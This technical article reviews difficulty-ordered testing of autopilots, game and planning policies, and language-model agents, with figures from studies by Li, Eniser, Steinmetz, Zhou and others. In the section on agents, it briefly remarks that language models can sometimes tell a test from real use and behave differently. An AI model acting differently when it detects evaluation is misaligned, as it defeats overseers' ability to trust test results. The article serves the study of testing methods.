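The merge that passes at 142 m and fails at 160 m was an invented example. Li, Sifakis and their co-authors looked for real ones in eight freely available autopilots, and concluded in July 2025 that five of them fail tests that are easier than ones they pass. These five are all four end-to-end systems and only one modular system, Apollo.

### Two rounds of tests

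Li and colleagues tested the modular systems in 2024. Apollo and Autoware are complete driving systems, while the other two come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. In their January 2025 paper, they tested the end-to-end systems in the same four situations (the merge, the lane change and the two kinds of crossing). MILE drives from camera images, while InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive also use lidar.

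For each starting position and speed of the ego vehicle, the researchers varied how far away the arriving car was and how far beyond the merge or junction the stationary car was. At traffic lights, they varied only the stationary car's distance. The results form a grid. If a rational system goes first safely at one point on the grid, it also passes at every point where both distances are at least as large.

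| | Modular systems | End-to-end systems |
|---|---|---|
| Input | exact positions and speeds from the simulator | simulated sensor data |
| Ego vehicle's starting speed | 0 to 20 m/s | 0 or 4 m/s |
| Arriving car's distance | 0 to 320 m | 0 to 40 m, or up to 520 m if the system always waited |
| Stationary car's distance | 0 to 320 m | 0 to 520 m |
| Verdicts per test | one | five |

The researchers ran each test five times on the end-to-end systems because Carla can produce different sensor data for the same situation. For the modular systems, they instead removed the sources of variation by switching off Apollo's multithreading, making Autoware's modules run in strict order, and fixing the random settings of the other two.

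In both rounds, the arriving car ran a copy of the autopilot under test. It can therefore react to the ego vehicle, although a test case is defined as a fixed course of events. If the arriving car brakes early, the test becomes easier, and if it brakes badly, it can hit the ego vehicle after a correct merge.

### Failures on easier tests

The table gives the July 2025 figures for what Li and colleagues call irrational safety failures, meaning failures on tests easier than ones the same system passed. They describe the percentages as shares of test cases, but those for InterFuser, MILE and Transfuser match shares of individual runs in the verdict tables they published in January. The run counts below come from adding up those verdicts.

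| System and situation | Failures on easier tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, merge | 1.7% (28 of 1,650 runs) | It hit the arriving car 23 times, and the arriving car hit it 5 times |
| InterFuser, lane change | 3.8% (28 of 730) | The arriving car hit it 20 times, and it hit the arriving car 8 times |
| MILE, traffic lights | 7.3% (11 of 150) | It was still in the junction when the cross traffic got a green light |
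| Transfuser, merge | 4.2% (64 of about 1,515) | The arriving car hit it 39 times, it hit the arriving car 21 times, and it left the road 4 times |
| LMDrive, merge | 4.9% | Mostly, it left the road |
| Apollo, lane change | 3.9% | Many were software failures, or Apollo stopped midway and blocked the other car |

These percentages depend on the choice of grid, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen on a road. Adding a hundred tests with both cars far away, which nearly every system passes, would have lowered all the figures. It is more useful to look at where the failures lie in the grid and whether they recur.

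Apollo's failures recur by design, since the researchers had made it repeatable. In one series of lane changes at 10 m/s, the stationary car was always 60 m ahead and only the arriving car's distance changed:

- At 60, 65 and 70 m, Apollo changed lanes safely.
- At 75 and 80 m, its software failed.
- From 85 to 95 m, it waited.
- From 100 m on, it changed lanes safely again.

In a series at 5 m/s, the arriving car was 160 m away. Apollo passed with the stationary car 35 m ahead, but its software failed at every tested distance from 40 to 160 m. It passed again from 165 m onward. A tester who relied on the pass at 35 m would have missed these failures. Apollo has a hand-written planner, so explicit rules don't guarantee that a system that passes one test will pass easier ones.

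Transfuser's failures are just as systematic, but nearly all of them come from one column of the grid. In all 60 of its crashes on easier merges, the stationary car was 440 m past the merge point. When Transfuser merged from a standstill with the arriving car 15, 20 or 25 m away, it passed all 15 runs with the stationary car at 400 m, failed all 15 at 440 m, and passed all 15 at 480 m.

Chance can't explain that pattern, and Li and colleagues give no reason for it. They report that the crashes happened after a safe merge, when one Transfuser failed to follow the other safely. Something about that stretch of the simulated road may have caused this, in which case the failure has little to do with merging. The grid went up in steps of 40 m. If it had skipped 440 m, Transfuser's only failures on easier merges would have been three isolated departures from the road.

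MILE's 7.3% may be due to chance. In 13 of the traffic-light tests from a standstill, the stationary car was at least 40 m past the junction, which is far more room than MILE needs to stop. MILE failed 20 of these 65 runs, or about 31%. It passed all five runs at 200 m and all five at 280 m, and the 7.3% consists of its 11 failures beyond 200 m. A car that fails 31% of the time at every distance would pass all five runs of a test with probability 0.69⁵, or about 0.16. It should therefore pass all five in about two of the 13 tests, as MILE did.

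So the distance may have made no difference to MILE. Its failure rate would then be the same on easier and harder tests, which would satisfy the condition that the rate must not rise as tests get easier. But five passes in five runs are weak evidence that MILE passes reliably, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

InterFuser's record contains both patterns. In five merges, the arriving car ran into it from behind. These crashes were scattered over the grid and each happened in only one of five runs, so they could reflect a small crash rate that is the same everywhere. Its other 23 failures in merges are harder to explain that way. In one series, InterFuser started at 4 m/s with the arriving car 4.2 m from the merge point. It waited safely in all five runs when the stationary car was 80 m ahead, and again at 280 m, but hit the arriving car in all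 five runs at 200 m. Only the stationary car's distance changed, so waiting would have been just as safe at 200 m. InterFuser failed here despite its hand-designed safety module.

The distinction between these failures and ordinary misjudgements depends partly on labelling. In one series of merges, Apollo started from a standstill with the arriving car 90 m away. It merged safely when the stationary car was 5 to 30 m ahead, waited when it was 35 to 85 m ahead, and drove into the side of the arriving car at every tested distance of 90 m or more. These are failures on easier tests by the July paper's definition, but that paper lists no such failures for Apollo's merges. It appears to count them among the failures at the switch from waiting to going, which it puts at 0.8% for Apollo.

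### The switch from waiting to going

Such failures at the switch, where a system stops waiting for the arriving car and starts to go first, were far more common. They usually happen because the system overestimates how quickly it can get across. The July 2025 figures for merges range from 0.8% for Apollo to 31.5% for LGSVL. For crossings with a yield sign, they range from 47.5% for Carla's autopilot to 71.5% for Transfuser, excluding LMDrive, which failed there almost regardless of the distances.

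MILE's merges from a standstill are a simple case of passing a harder test and failing an easier one. With the stationary car at least 40 m ahead, MILE waited safely when the arriving car was 7.5 m away. When the arriving car was 10 m away, MILE went and hit it in every run. At 12.5 m or more, it merged safely in every run. MILE's threshold for going is slightly too low, like that of the car in the invented example, which goes whenever the arriving car is more than 130 m away.

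The 71.5% has a different explanation. Transfuser never gave way safely at the yield sign and went whether or not another car was coming. It therefore failed almost every run when the other car started within 25 m, and passed almost every run when that car started farther away. Seven of the ten distances in the grid were 25 m or less, which accounts for nearly all of the 71.5%. Extending the grid to 80 m in steps of 5 m would have cut the figure to about 40% without any change in Transfuser's driving.

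Most of these failures were breaches of the rule that only one car may be in the junction at a time. Transfuser collided with the other car only when both started at the edge of the junction and Transfuser was at a standstill. Its behaviour at the yield sign was also close to rational, in that once it passed at some distance, it passed at nearly every greater one. Inferring results on easier tests from harder ones would therefore have worked well for Transfuser, even though it ignores yield signs.

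Apollo also had the only cases of what Li and colleagues call irrational overcaution, where an autopilot waits even though it went first in a harder test. This happened in 12.7% of Apollo's merge tests, nearly all of them merges that it approached at 15 m/s. It mostly went first when the arriving car started 65 to 80 m away, waited when that car started 90 to 150 m away, and went first again from 160 m.

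In the 2024 account of these runs by Li and colleagues, the arriving car was also running Apollo, and the ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road in both the shorter and the middle range. From 90 m or more, the arriving car had time to shift sideways within its lane and drive past. From 80 m or less it did not, so it stopped and let the ego vehicle go. The arriving car's response determined which went first, so the 12.7% reflects how two copies of Apollo interact at least as much as how one of them decides.

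Three of the four end-to-end systems provide no evidence on whether a system that changes lanes safely in one test also does so in easier ones, because they couldn't change lanes in the test. MILE and LMDrive failed to change lanes even when they were alone on the road and their route required it. Transfuser could change lanes only if it was at least 45 m from a stationary car in its own lane, and the test put that car 1.9 m ahead.

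Transfuser also waited in every traffic-light test, which the July paper counts as a failure to make progress. But its top speed is 4 m/s and the junction was 20 m across, so even at full speed, crossing would have taken all five seconds allowed. Li and colleagues had themselves concluded in January that Transfuser had no safe way to proceed.

The July paper's text and table also disagree about LMDrive. The text reports failures at the switch in at least two situations for all eight systems, but the table shows them for LMDrive only in merges. The text reports LMDrive's general failure at yield signs in one of two starting states, while the table shows it in both. The text also omits LMDrive from the systems that never changed lanes, although the table and the January results include it. These discrepancies don't affect the 4.9% for merges, but they make LMDrive's entries the least reliable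 of the eight.

### Passing at yellow and driving through red

In the traffic-light tests, the light turned yellow just after each run began. InterFuser cleared the junction in time in every run except those that started from a standstill with the stationary car 0 or 2.8 m past the junction. MILE passed every run that began at 4 m/s, except those with the stationary car right at the exit.

Li and colleagues then tested both systems at a red light, and both drove through it. Both had nearly passed the hardest tests for this situation, and the researchers suggest they may have done so because they don't stop for red lights. Always driving on would look like good decision-making in a test where it is safe to go.

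By the definition of the criticality order, the red light is a harder test than the yellow one. This result still looks like the clearest failure on an easier test in either paper, because stopping at a red light is about the simplest thing a driver does. At the red light, the car's only safe response is to stay where it is, while at the yellow light it can safely stay or go. Every safe response to the red light is therefore safe at the yellow one, but not the other way round, so even a perfectly rational system could pass at yellow and fail at red.

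The gap comes from the choice of tests. CCTest looks for the hardest case in which going first is still safe. These two cars accelerate quickly, so it found such cases at both starting speeds, and almost none of their traffic-light tests required them to stop. Apollo accelerates more slowly and can't clear the junction in time from a standstill, so some of its tests did require a stop. A tester can close the gap by adding a second set of tests in which waiting is the only safe response. These tests take little work because they don't require calculating critical distances.

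Whether InterFuser stops at a red light seems to depend on how it arrives, which is another case of the entry-state problem. On longer routes in the Carla Leaderboard, it ran between 0.11 and 0.69 red lights per kilometre, depending on the set of routes. It usually stopped for a red light, often in the middle of the road well before the junction, and then missed several green phases. But when the test began at the junction, it drove through red.

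### How the Carla Leaderboard ranks the same four systems

The Leaderboard scores each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a factor for every incident: 0.5 if the car hits a pedestrian, 0.6 if it hits a vehicle, 0.7 if it runs a red light and 0.8 if it ignores a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

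Li and colleagues ran the four end-to-end systems on four sets of Leaderboard routes. They also reviewed the accidents with pedestrians and vehicles by hand to decide who was at fault. The last column shows how many accidents in ordinary traffic they attributed to the system under test.

| System | Scores on the four sets of routes | Accidents it caused in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 55.8 to 79.5 | 14 |
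| Transfuser | 49.1 to 76.1 | 37 |
| MILE | 10.0 to 65.9 | 14 |
| LMDrive | 19.5 to 41.5 | 14 |

Transfuser came second on every set of routes, although it caused almost half of the 79 accidents. MILE lost points mainly in deliberately dangerous Leaderboard situations in which a pedestrian or cyclist crosses at a constant speed and may hit the side of the car. The researchers doubt that a car can always avoid such accidents. LMDrive's accident count makes it look safer than it was, because it often took a wrong turn or got stuck and so covered less distance.

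The ranking is a poor guide to which systems are consistent from harder to easier tests. InterFuser had the best scores but failed easier tests in two situations. MILE had the lowest single score, 10.0, but was the most predictable of the four in merges. It got the same verdict in all five runs of every merge test.

The two methods also found different faults. The Leaderboard recorded no merge accidents for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, while CCTest produced them for all four systems. Background traffic on the Leaderboard starts from random positions, so it seldom creates a close merge. The random starts also mean that the Leaderboard never repeats a situation with one distance changed, so it can't show whether a system that passes one case would also pass an easier one. However, the Leaderboard found faults that CCTest had left out. For example, MILE ran as many as 1.71 red lights per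 kilometre.

### Does learning explain the difference?

All four end-to-end systems failed easier tests, compared with one of the four modular systems. If both kinds were equally likely to fail them, the five that failed would include all four end-to-end systems about 7% of the time (one-sided p = 0.07). This is weak evidence of a difference at best, and the eight systems aren't independent samples. For example, InterFuser and LMDrive have the same first author.

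The comparison also favours the modular systems. Each modular system received one verdict per test, while each end-to-end system had five chances to fail. A system that fails a test 10% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs. The researchers removed randomness from the modular systems, which also removed any occasional failures it might have caused. A set-up with one repeatable verdict per test could not have produced MILE's 7.3%.

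The modular systems also received the exact position and speed of every car, so the tests never exercised their perception. The end-to-end systems had to work these out from simulated sensor data that varied between runs, so their extra failures could come from perception rather than from how they choose a manoeuvre. A modular system with a trained perception network might do no better than the end-to-end systems if it had to use its own sensors.

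The difference in speed, by contrast, may have favored the end-to-end systems. The arriving car in the modular merges could drive at 22.2 m/s, while the end-to-end systems have top speeds of 4 to 6.5 m/s. If a car merges half a second late, an arriving car has come 11 m closer at 22.2 m/s, but only 2.5 m closer at 5 m/s. Li and colleagues warn that such low speeds can hide design flaws. The end-to-end systems might therefore have failed more often in traffic as fast as Apollo's.

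They are also research systems published between 2022 and 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current learned drivers. The results still show that the inference from harder to easier tests can fail systematically, both in a hand-written planner (Apollo) and in trained networks (InterFuser and Transfuser). They don't show whether learning makes this more likely.

A fairer comparison would give every system the same sensor data and the same number of runs, and would move the arriving car along a fixed path so that it can't react to the autopilot. The researchers could also test decision-making separately from perception by giving a trained planner exact positions and speeds. If the planner still passed at 400 m, failed at 440 m and passed at 480 m, the fault would be in how it makes decisions.

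## Testing game and planning policies on easier versions of the same task

InterFuser crashed in merges that were easier than ones it had passed, so a tester can't safely skip easier tests after it passes a harder one. These crashes are still useful for finding faults, because the pass on the harder merge shows that the crash on the easier one was avoidable.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) used the same reasoning in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* to build a bug detector for learned game-playing policies. They make a game state easier, for example by removing an obstacle, and run the policy on both versions. If the policy solves the harder version but fails the easier one, they report a bug. The detector searches for cases that must be absent for Li and colleagues' method to work.

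### How a solved task proves a fault

A failure counts against a policy only if the task was solvable. Checking this normally means solving the task, and people often train a policy because the task is too hard to solve in other ways. Eniser and colleagues point out that earlier test methods assumed a well-designed system could avoid the failure.

The policy's own success on a harder version removes the need for that assumption. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and P\*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve there. A state is a bug if P(π, s) > P\*(s). State t relaxes state s if, for every policy, there is a policy for t that succeeds at least whenever the first one succeeds from s, given the same random events. It follows that P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). If π then fails more often from t than from s,

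P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t),

so some other policy would do better from t, and t is a bug. The last inequality is a violation of the condition that the risk of failure must not rise as a test gets easier.

Without randomness, the definition requires only that t is solvable if s is. This is the looser order from Li and colleagues' January 2025 paper, in which all passable tests tie. Testers can't use that order to find the hardest test, but detecting a bug requires only knowing that the failed task was solvable. The looser order also covers a driver who always waits five seconds and then goes. This driver can pass a test but crash when the arriving car is moved farther away. The crash is a bug because a safe response still exists at the greater distance.

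### Bugs in three games

Eniser and colleagues' tool, π-fuzz, works in four steps:

1. It takes random walks through the game and keeps each new state that differs enough from those it already has.
2. It runs the policy from each of these states with a fixed random seed, so that the same random events occur in every comparison.
3. If the policy fails, the tool tries up to 500 slightly harder versions of the state. If the policy solves any of them, the original state is a bug.
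4. If the policy succeeds, an extended version of the tool tries up to 500 slightly easier versions. Every failure among them is a bug.

Each version differs from the original by one small change, because large changes seldom reveal anything. A policy that solves a state will probably also solve a much easier one, and a policy that fails on a state will probably fail on a much harder one.

The table shows how many bugs the tool found in 24 hours without the extension in step 4, averaged over eight runs.

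| Game | Policy's average reward | How to make a state easier | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (drive through two lanes of traffic) | 21, with a maximum of about 30 | Remove a car ahead | 71.2 |
| Lunar Lander (land a craft on its legs) | 175, with a maximum of 200 | Lower the ground | 59.1 |
| Bipedal Walker (walk over rough ground) | 302, with 300 for reaching the end | Smooth the ground | 13.3 |

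All three policies play well on average but fail some tasks that are easier than ones they solve. The tool found many more bugs with the extension.

Eniser and colleagues rely on simple knowledge of each game, not a formal proof, to judge that the changed state is easier. They suggest that testers could similarly add fuel or postpone a deadline. The argument holds in Highway because the other cars never change lane or speed, so decisions that avoid all of them also avoid the ones left after the tool removes a car. It is weaker in Lunar Lander, where the engine firings that ended in a soft landing on high ground would leave the craft in the air above lower ground. A safe landing almost certainly still exists, but it needs further actions, so the old solution doesn't demonstrate it.

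Highway is small enough to compute the right answer for every state. The tool found 71.2 (89%) of the 79.8 bugs in its sample under the fixed random events. A simpler rule found 40.3. It reports a bug if the policy chooses a different first action in the easier version and then fails it. Counting every crash as a bug would have produced many false alarms. In Lunar Lander, a search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable.

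Eniser and colleagues also tested a version that estimates failure rates from 50 runs per state. It found 553.2 of the 588.7 bugs in Highway, but not all of these show the policy doing worse on an easier task. The tool reports a bug if any of up to 500 harder states has a lower measured failure rate than the state under test. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time everywhere, and fails five of its 50 runs from the state under test. Each harder state then has about a 43% chance of showing fewer than five failures, so the tool will almost certainly report a bug. The report may still be correct, since a better policy may exist, but this policy is no worse on the easier task.

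The fixed-seed results are better evidence of real violations. In Lunar Lander, the policy's measured failure rate was higher from the easier state in 98% of the cases the tool had reported. But with up to 500 attempts to find a contrast for each failure, even these counts don't show how often a tester would be wrong to infer one pass from another.

The totals also depend on how different the states have to be. When Eniser and colleagues dropped that requirement, the count for the same Lunar Lander policy rose from 59.1 to 336.2.

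### Avoidable and unavoidable failures in planning

Classical planning covers problems with fully known rules and no randomness, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels by truck. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022) tested ASNets, neural networks that learn from small planning problems and then attempt larger ones of the same kind. They call a state a bug if another policy starting there would reach the goal when the tested policy wouldn't, or would reach it at lower cost.

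They generated test states by random walks that favoured states from which the policy does badly. Where every action can be undone, every state is solvable, so every failure is avoidable. For three kinds of problem with dead ends, they wrote special programs to decide whether a state was solvable. The table compares those three with Blocksworld, which has no dead ends. The figures are averages over the problems of each kind.

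| Kind of problem | Test states per problem | Solved by the policy | Share of failures that were avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 144.6 | 28.3 | 100% |
| Floortile | 186.2 | 1.5 | 4.6% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 139.3 | 8.0 | 1.1% |
| Spanner | 142.8 | 2.9 | 0% |

A tester who counted failures would rank the Spanner policy among the worst, with about 140 per problem, even though all of them were unavoidable. The Blocksworld policy failed less often, but it could have avoided every failure.

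Such programs don't exist for most tasks, so Steinmetz and colleagues also looked for better solutions directly. One of their methods tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue. If the policy now reaches the goal, its earlier failure was avoidable. This method identified 65.3% of the avoidable failures in Blocksworld.

They also proved that comparing two states can't replace this search if the comparison uses only upper and lower limits on the cost of solving each state. Whenever such a comparison reveals a bug, the upper limit for the state under test is enough to reveal it. A comparison therefore helps only if it adds knowledge about how the two states are related, such as that one is the other with an obstacle removed.

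### Calculating how much easier a task is

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, compute this relation automatically. Let h\*(s) be the cost of the cheapest solution from state s, and c(s) the cost of the policy's solution. Their program calculates a number D(s, t) that is never more than h\*(s) − h\*(t), so t is easier than s by at least D(s, t). State t is a bug if

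c(t) > c(s) − D(s, t).

The policy's solution from s costs at least h\*(s), so some solution from t costs at most c(s) − D(s, t).

This catches faults that a plain ranking misses. Suppose the best solution to t takes at least 3 units less than the best solution to s, and the policy uses 10 units on s and 9 on t. The policy did better on the easier task, but t has a solution that takes at most 7 units, so t is a bug. D can also be negative. If the best solution to t takes at most 2 units more than the best solution to s, and the policy uses 10 on s and 13 on t, then t has a solution that takes at most 12 units. It is a bug even though it may be the harder task.

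To calculate D, the program splits the variables that describe a state into small groups, finds a value for each group and adds the values. This calculation needs a complete formal description of every action and its effects. Planning problems come with this description, but a camera-based autopilot or an agent on the open web does not.

Comparison alone still misses many bugs. In Gripper problems, Eisenhut and colleagues compared each test state with up to ten altered versions and identified 11.0% of the test states as bugs, while all their methods together identified 84.1%. In Satellite, the figures were 42.7% and 58.4%. They made so few comparisons because ASNets are slow to run. But comparison also can't detect waste when a policy wastes the same amount on every task.

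The best method overall combined comparison with search. It kept the lowest known cost for every state and used D to pass each improvement to related states. It identified 84.1% in Gripper and 58.1% in Satellite. Comparison without the computationally intensive search usually found its bugs sooner than search did.

### Searching for failures without a difficulty order

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba et al., 2022) shows in another way that a failure was avoidable. It tests agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search program first plays a level by trial and error, backtracking whenever Mario dies, until it finds a complete route. The points it had to backtrack to are dangerous but survivable, since the successful route passes through them.

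Each test replays the route up to one of these points and then gives the agent control for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies. The search used only running and jumping to the right, which every tested agent could also do, so no agent failed because it lacked a necessary move.

After 80,000 training games, the agent with the most available moves failed about 38% of these tests, and the agent with only two moves failed 10%. Tappler and colleagues also handed over control slightly before or after each dangerous point, which exposed failures near two points where the agent had passed the original tests.

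If an agent falls into every wide pit, π-fuzz reports a bug only if the agent clears a harder version of one of those pits. It reports no bugs for an agent that fails every task. Tappler and colleagues' tests catch the agent that falls into wide pits, because their search has shown that the pits can be cleared. But their tests stay close to one route through the level. π-fuzz starts from states reached by random walks, and can prove a fault there even if no one has found a solution.

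Other tools look only for failures. STARLA, from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), searches for failing runs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising candidates. MDPFuzz, which *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) re-examined, changes test inputs at random and favours those whose outcomes are unlike earlier ones. These searches can find failures even when no harder solved version of the task is known, but a failing run alone doesn't show that the agent could have done better.

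A few faults can also account for a long list of failures, as they did for DoppelTest's 52 accidents. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) therefore argue that testers should look for varied faults instead of as many failures as possible.

These experiments from 2022 to 2024 used networks trained for a single game or a single kind of planning problem, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often newer agents fail. The method of comparing related tasks has since spread to *Gimitest* (2026), a general tool for testing policies, and to *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which applies it to robots whose networks turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *Gimitest* notes that passing such comparisons is necessary for a correct policy but not sufficient.

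### Training on the failures that tests find

If tests reveal where a policy fails, engineers can train it on those cases. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues did this for Super Mario agents in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024). They collected recordings of successful play near each point where an agent had failed, then retrained the agent on a mix of these recordings and its own games.

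On the fourth level, the first round of repair made the agent less safe overall. It fixed most of the failures the tests had found but caused failures in tests the agent used to pass. After a second round, only one test still failed, in three of five repetitions of the experiment.

On the third level, the first round cut the share of failed tests to nearly zero, but the agent scored poorly because it now died at a place no test covered. The researchers added recordings from that place, and the second round raised the score while keeping test failures low. Simply training the original agents for another 15,000 games didn't make them safer on either level.

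The researchers used the same tests to select repairs and measure their success, so the tests couldn't detect a failure that a repair had moved elsewhere. The researchers noticed such a failure on the third level only because they also looked at the score.

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, test the policy during training. Before training, they generate 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each pair containing a harder and an easier version of the same task. Fifty times during training, they run the policy on every pair. If it earns less reward on the easier version than on the harder one in every repetition, they add the easier version to a list. Up to half of the later training games start from states on that list.

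They compared this with ordinary training in six environments, five times each. The number of bugs fell clearly in Lunar Lander and Highway and slightly in two grid-world games. Results were mixed in Bipedal Walker and in a simulated road junction, where bugs became more common among policies within one reward range. The new training also produced high-scoring policies slightly less often.

A pair counts as a bug when the policy does better on the harder version than on the easier one, so it can stop counting because the policy got worse on the harder version. Eniser and colleagues compared policies that earned similar rewards, which makes this explanation less likely. A bigger limitation is that they counted bugs in the same pairs that supplied the extra training states, so the policies may have learned those states without becoming more consistent on others.

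Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *On Picking Good Policies*, did measure the effect on new problems, but they used bugs to choose between policies rather than to retrain one. They saved 240 versions of an ASNets policy for each of ten kinds of planning problem. They picked one version by how many validation problems it solved, and another by a score that also counted bugs.

On separate test problems, picking a version by the score that included bugs lowered the share of buggy states from 66.7% to 47.5% in Miconic and from 30.3% to 21.4% in Transport. The share fell by about five percentage points in two other kinds of problem and changed little in the remaining six. In Spanner, the version picked this way had fewer bugs but solved only 73 of 84 test problems on average, compared with about 82 for the other version. Most of these bugs were solutions that reached the goal less efficiently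 than they could have.

Using the same score to decide which versions to train further helped mainly when training time was short. With the longest training time, it rarely improved the result and sometimes made it worse.

Retraining can therefore reduce known violations, but it produces a new policy, and the tests the old policy passed are no longer evidence about the new one. On the fourth Super Mario level, the agent became less safe after the first repair, but a tester who reran only the failed tests would have recorded an improvement.

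## Ordering tests by difficulty for language-model agents

Taking a car out of Highway makes the game easier, but two jobs for a language-model agent seldom differ so simply. It isn't obvious, for example, whether booking a meeting room is harder than filing an expense report. A tester could rank such tasks in three ways:

- By inclusion, where the easier task is the harder one with a requirement removed. Every correct way of doing the harder task is then also a correct way of doing the easier one.
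- By human difficulty, where people fail the harder task more often or take longer over it.
- By model difficulty, where other models fail the harder task more often.

Of the three orders, only inclusion has the logical form that Li and colleagues' method requires. The other two compare failure rates or times, so they can rank one task as easier than another even if nothing that solves the harder task would solve the easier one.

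### A room booking with one requirement removed

Suppose an agent works in a simulated office with a calendar, email and a page for booking rooms. The harder task is to book a room with a video screen for eight people on Thursday morning. The easier task is the same but doesn't require the screen. The page lists 40 free slots, of which 25 are in rooms with at least eight seats. Only two slots have a screen, and both are among those 25. The oracle checks the final booking, so two bookings pass the harder task and 25 pass the easier one.

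An agent can still pass the harder task and fail the easier one, because the screen requirement can hide a fault. For example, an agent might never check the number of seats. On the harder task, it filters for rooms with video screens and books the first of the two remaining slots. It passes because both rooms happen to be large enough. On the easier task, it has no filter to apply, so it books the first of the 40 slots, which is in a room for only four people.

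This is the same gap as at the merge. The agent could have repeated its earlier clicks, but a different instruction led it to make different ones.

Removing a requirement doesn't always produce inclusion either. If the task is to book the cheapest room with a screen, dropping the screen requirement can make a different room the right answer. A limit on the agent's authority can also change the right answer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives the example of a payment agent that can make a standard transfer but must ask for approval when the amount exceeds its authority. A test with an amount within that limit looks easier, but the correct response changes from asking to paying, so neither test includes the other.

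Inclusion also can't rank the room booking against the expense report, because no sequence of clicks that books a room also files a report. Human difficulty and model difficulty can rank them. Suppose an office worker takes 25 minutes to file the report and two to book the room, and that 6 of 20 other agents completed the report while 17 completed the booking. The report is harder by both measures, but an agent that has filed it could not book the room by repeating anything it did.

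Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use and may then behave differently. Applying any of these results to a real office therefore requires assuming that this didn't happen, an assumption the driving method doesn't need.

### The same answer with a red herring added

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) comes close to testing the inclusion order on real models. The study gave language models a graduate economics exam in which some versions of each task contained a red herring. If the red herring leaves the right answer unchanged, the inclusion order ranks the versions with and without it as equally difficult, because both accept the same answers.

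Adding the red herring lowered the models' accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, so tasks with and without it were not equally hard for them. The drop was 21.4 points when the analysis excluded tasks that a model solved less than half the time without the red herring. Inclusion therefore compares what counts as correct, which is only part of what makes a task hard for a model.

On average, the models did better without the distraction, as a tester would hope. But a model may still have done worse without it on some tasks, and the inference has to hold for each pair.

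The experiment also rules out ordering tests by asking the model how hard each task is. Each model rated every version from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings identified the very hardest tasks, but below that they barely matched the model's success. The red herring reduced success most on problems the model had rated as easy.

### Tasks that people find easy

If a model made errors only on tasks that people find hard, its tests could be ordered by how hard people judge them to be. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) call the match between human difficulty and model errors "difficulty concordance". They measured it for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023.

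The researchers used five kinds of question: additions, anagrams, geography, science and edits to a given text. They measured difficulty differently for each kind, for example by the number of digits carried in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. A study with human participants helped them convert these measures to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. They then put each question to the models in 15 wordings.

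Accuracy fell clearly as questions became harder for humans, except when BLOOM did addition. But the models generally made mistakes at every level of difficulty. The only exception was GPT-4, which answered easy science questions almost perfectly. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the simplest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but still failed "Add 3913 and 92".

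A tester could use this correlation to predict that a model will do better on a batch of easy questions than on a batch of hard ones. Skipping the easy questions requires a much stronger relationship, in which a model that passes one level makes almost no errors at the levels below it.

Those models are now outdated, but the mismatch remains. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles with spelling constraints. People found "loll" 83.4% of the time, while models missed it 98.3% of the time. Models also missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although these words are in their vocabulary.

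Difficulty for humans also depends on how one measures it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that grade short written answers, treats a question as hard for humans if human graders disagree about the scores. This measure did not explain which questions the models graded badly. Graders may disagree because the marking rules are vague, while a model may struggle with children's spelling.

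*The Shared Word* (November 2026) sorts 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an open-weight model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles with no correct human judgments and 46.8% of those with three. Smaller models' results followed the human order less closely. Mistral 7B solved 6.4% of the puzzles with one correct judgment but 1.9% of those with two, though with about 50 puzzles in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

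GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles by hand and found no single cause for the human failures. So human failure is also a poor guide to difficulty at the hard end of the scale, where a tester would look for the hardest task an agent can still pass.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single questions. An agent's task has many steps, any of which can cause a failure, so there is little reason to expect human difficulty to predict agents' failures more accurately than it predicts failures on single questions.

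### Difficulty estimated from other models

The spelling puzzles give a reason to order tests by a different measure, difficulty estimated from other models' results. How hard each puzzle was for one model correlated with how hard it was for another at 0.457 on average, higher than the correlation between any model and human solvers. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure difficulty at different levels of detail.

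The usual tool for this is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It takes a table of who passed which question and estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability p that an agent with ability α passes a task of difficulty θ satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ,

where β is a positive number shared by all agents. With β = 1, an agent of ability 2 passes a task of difficulty 0 about 88% of the time and a task of difficulty 3 about 27% of the time.

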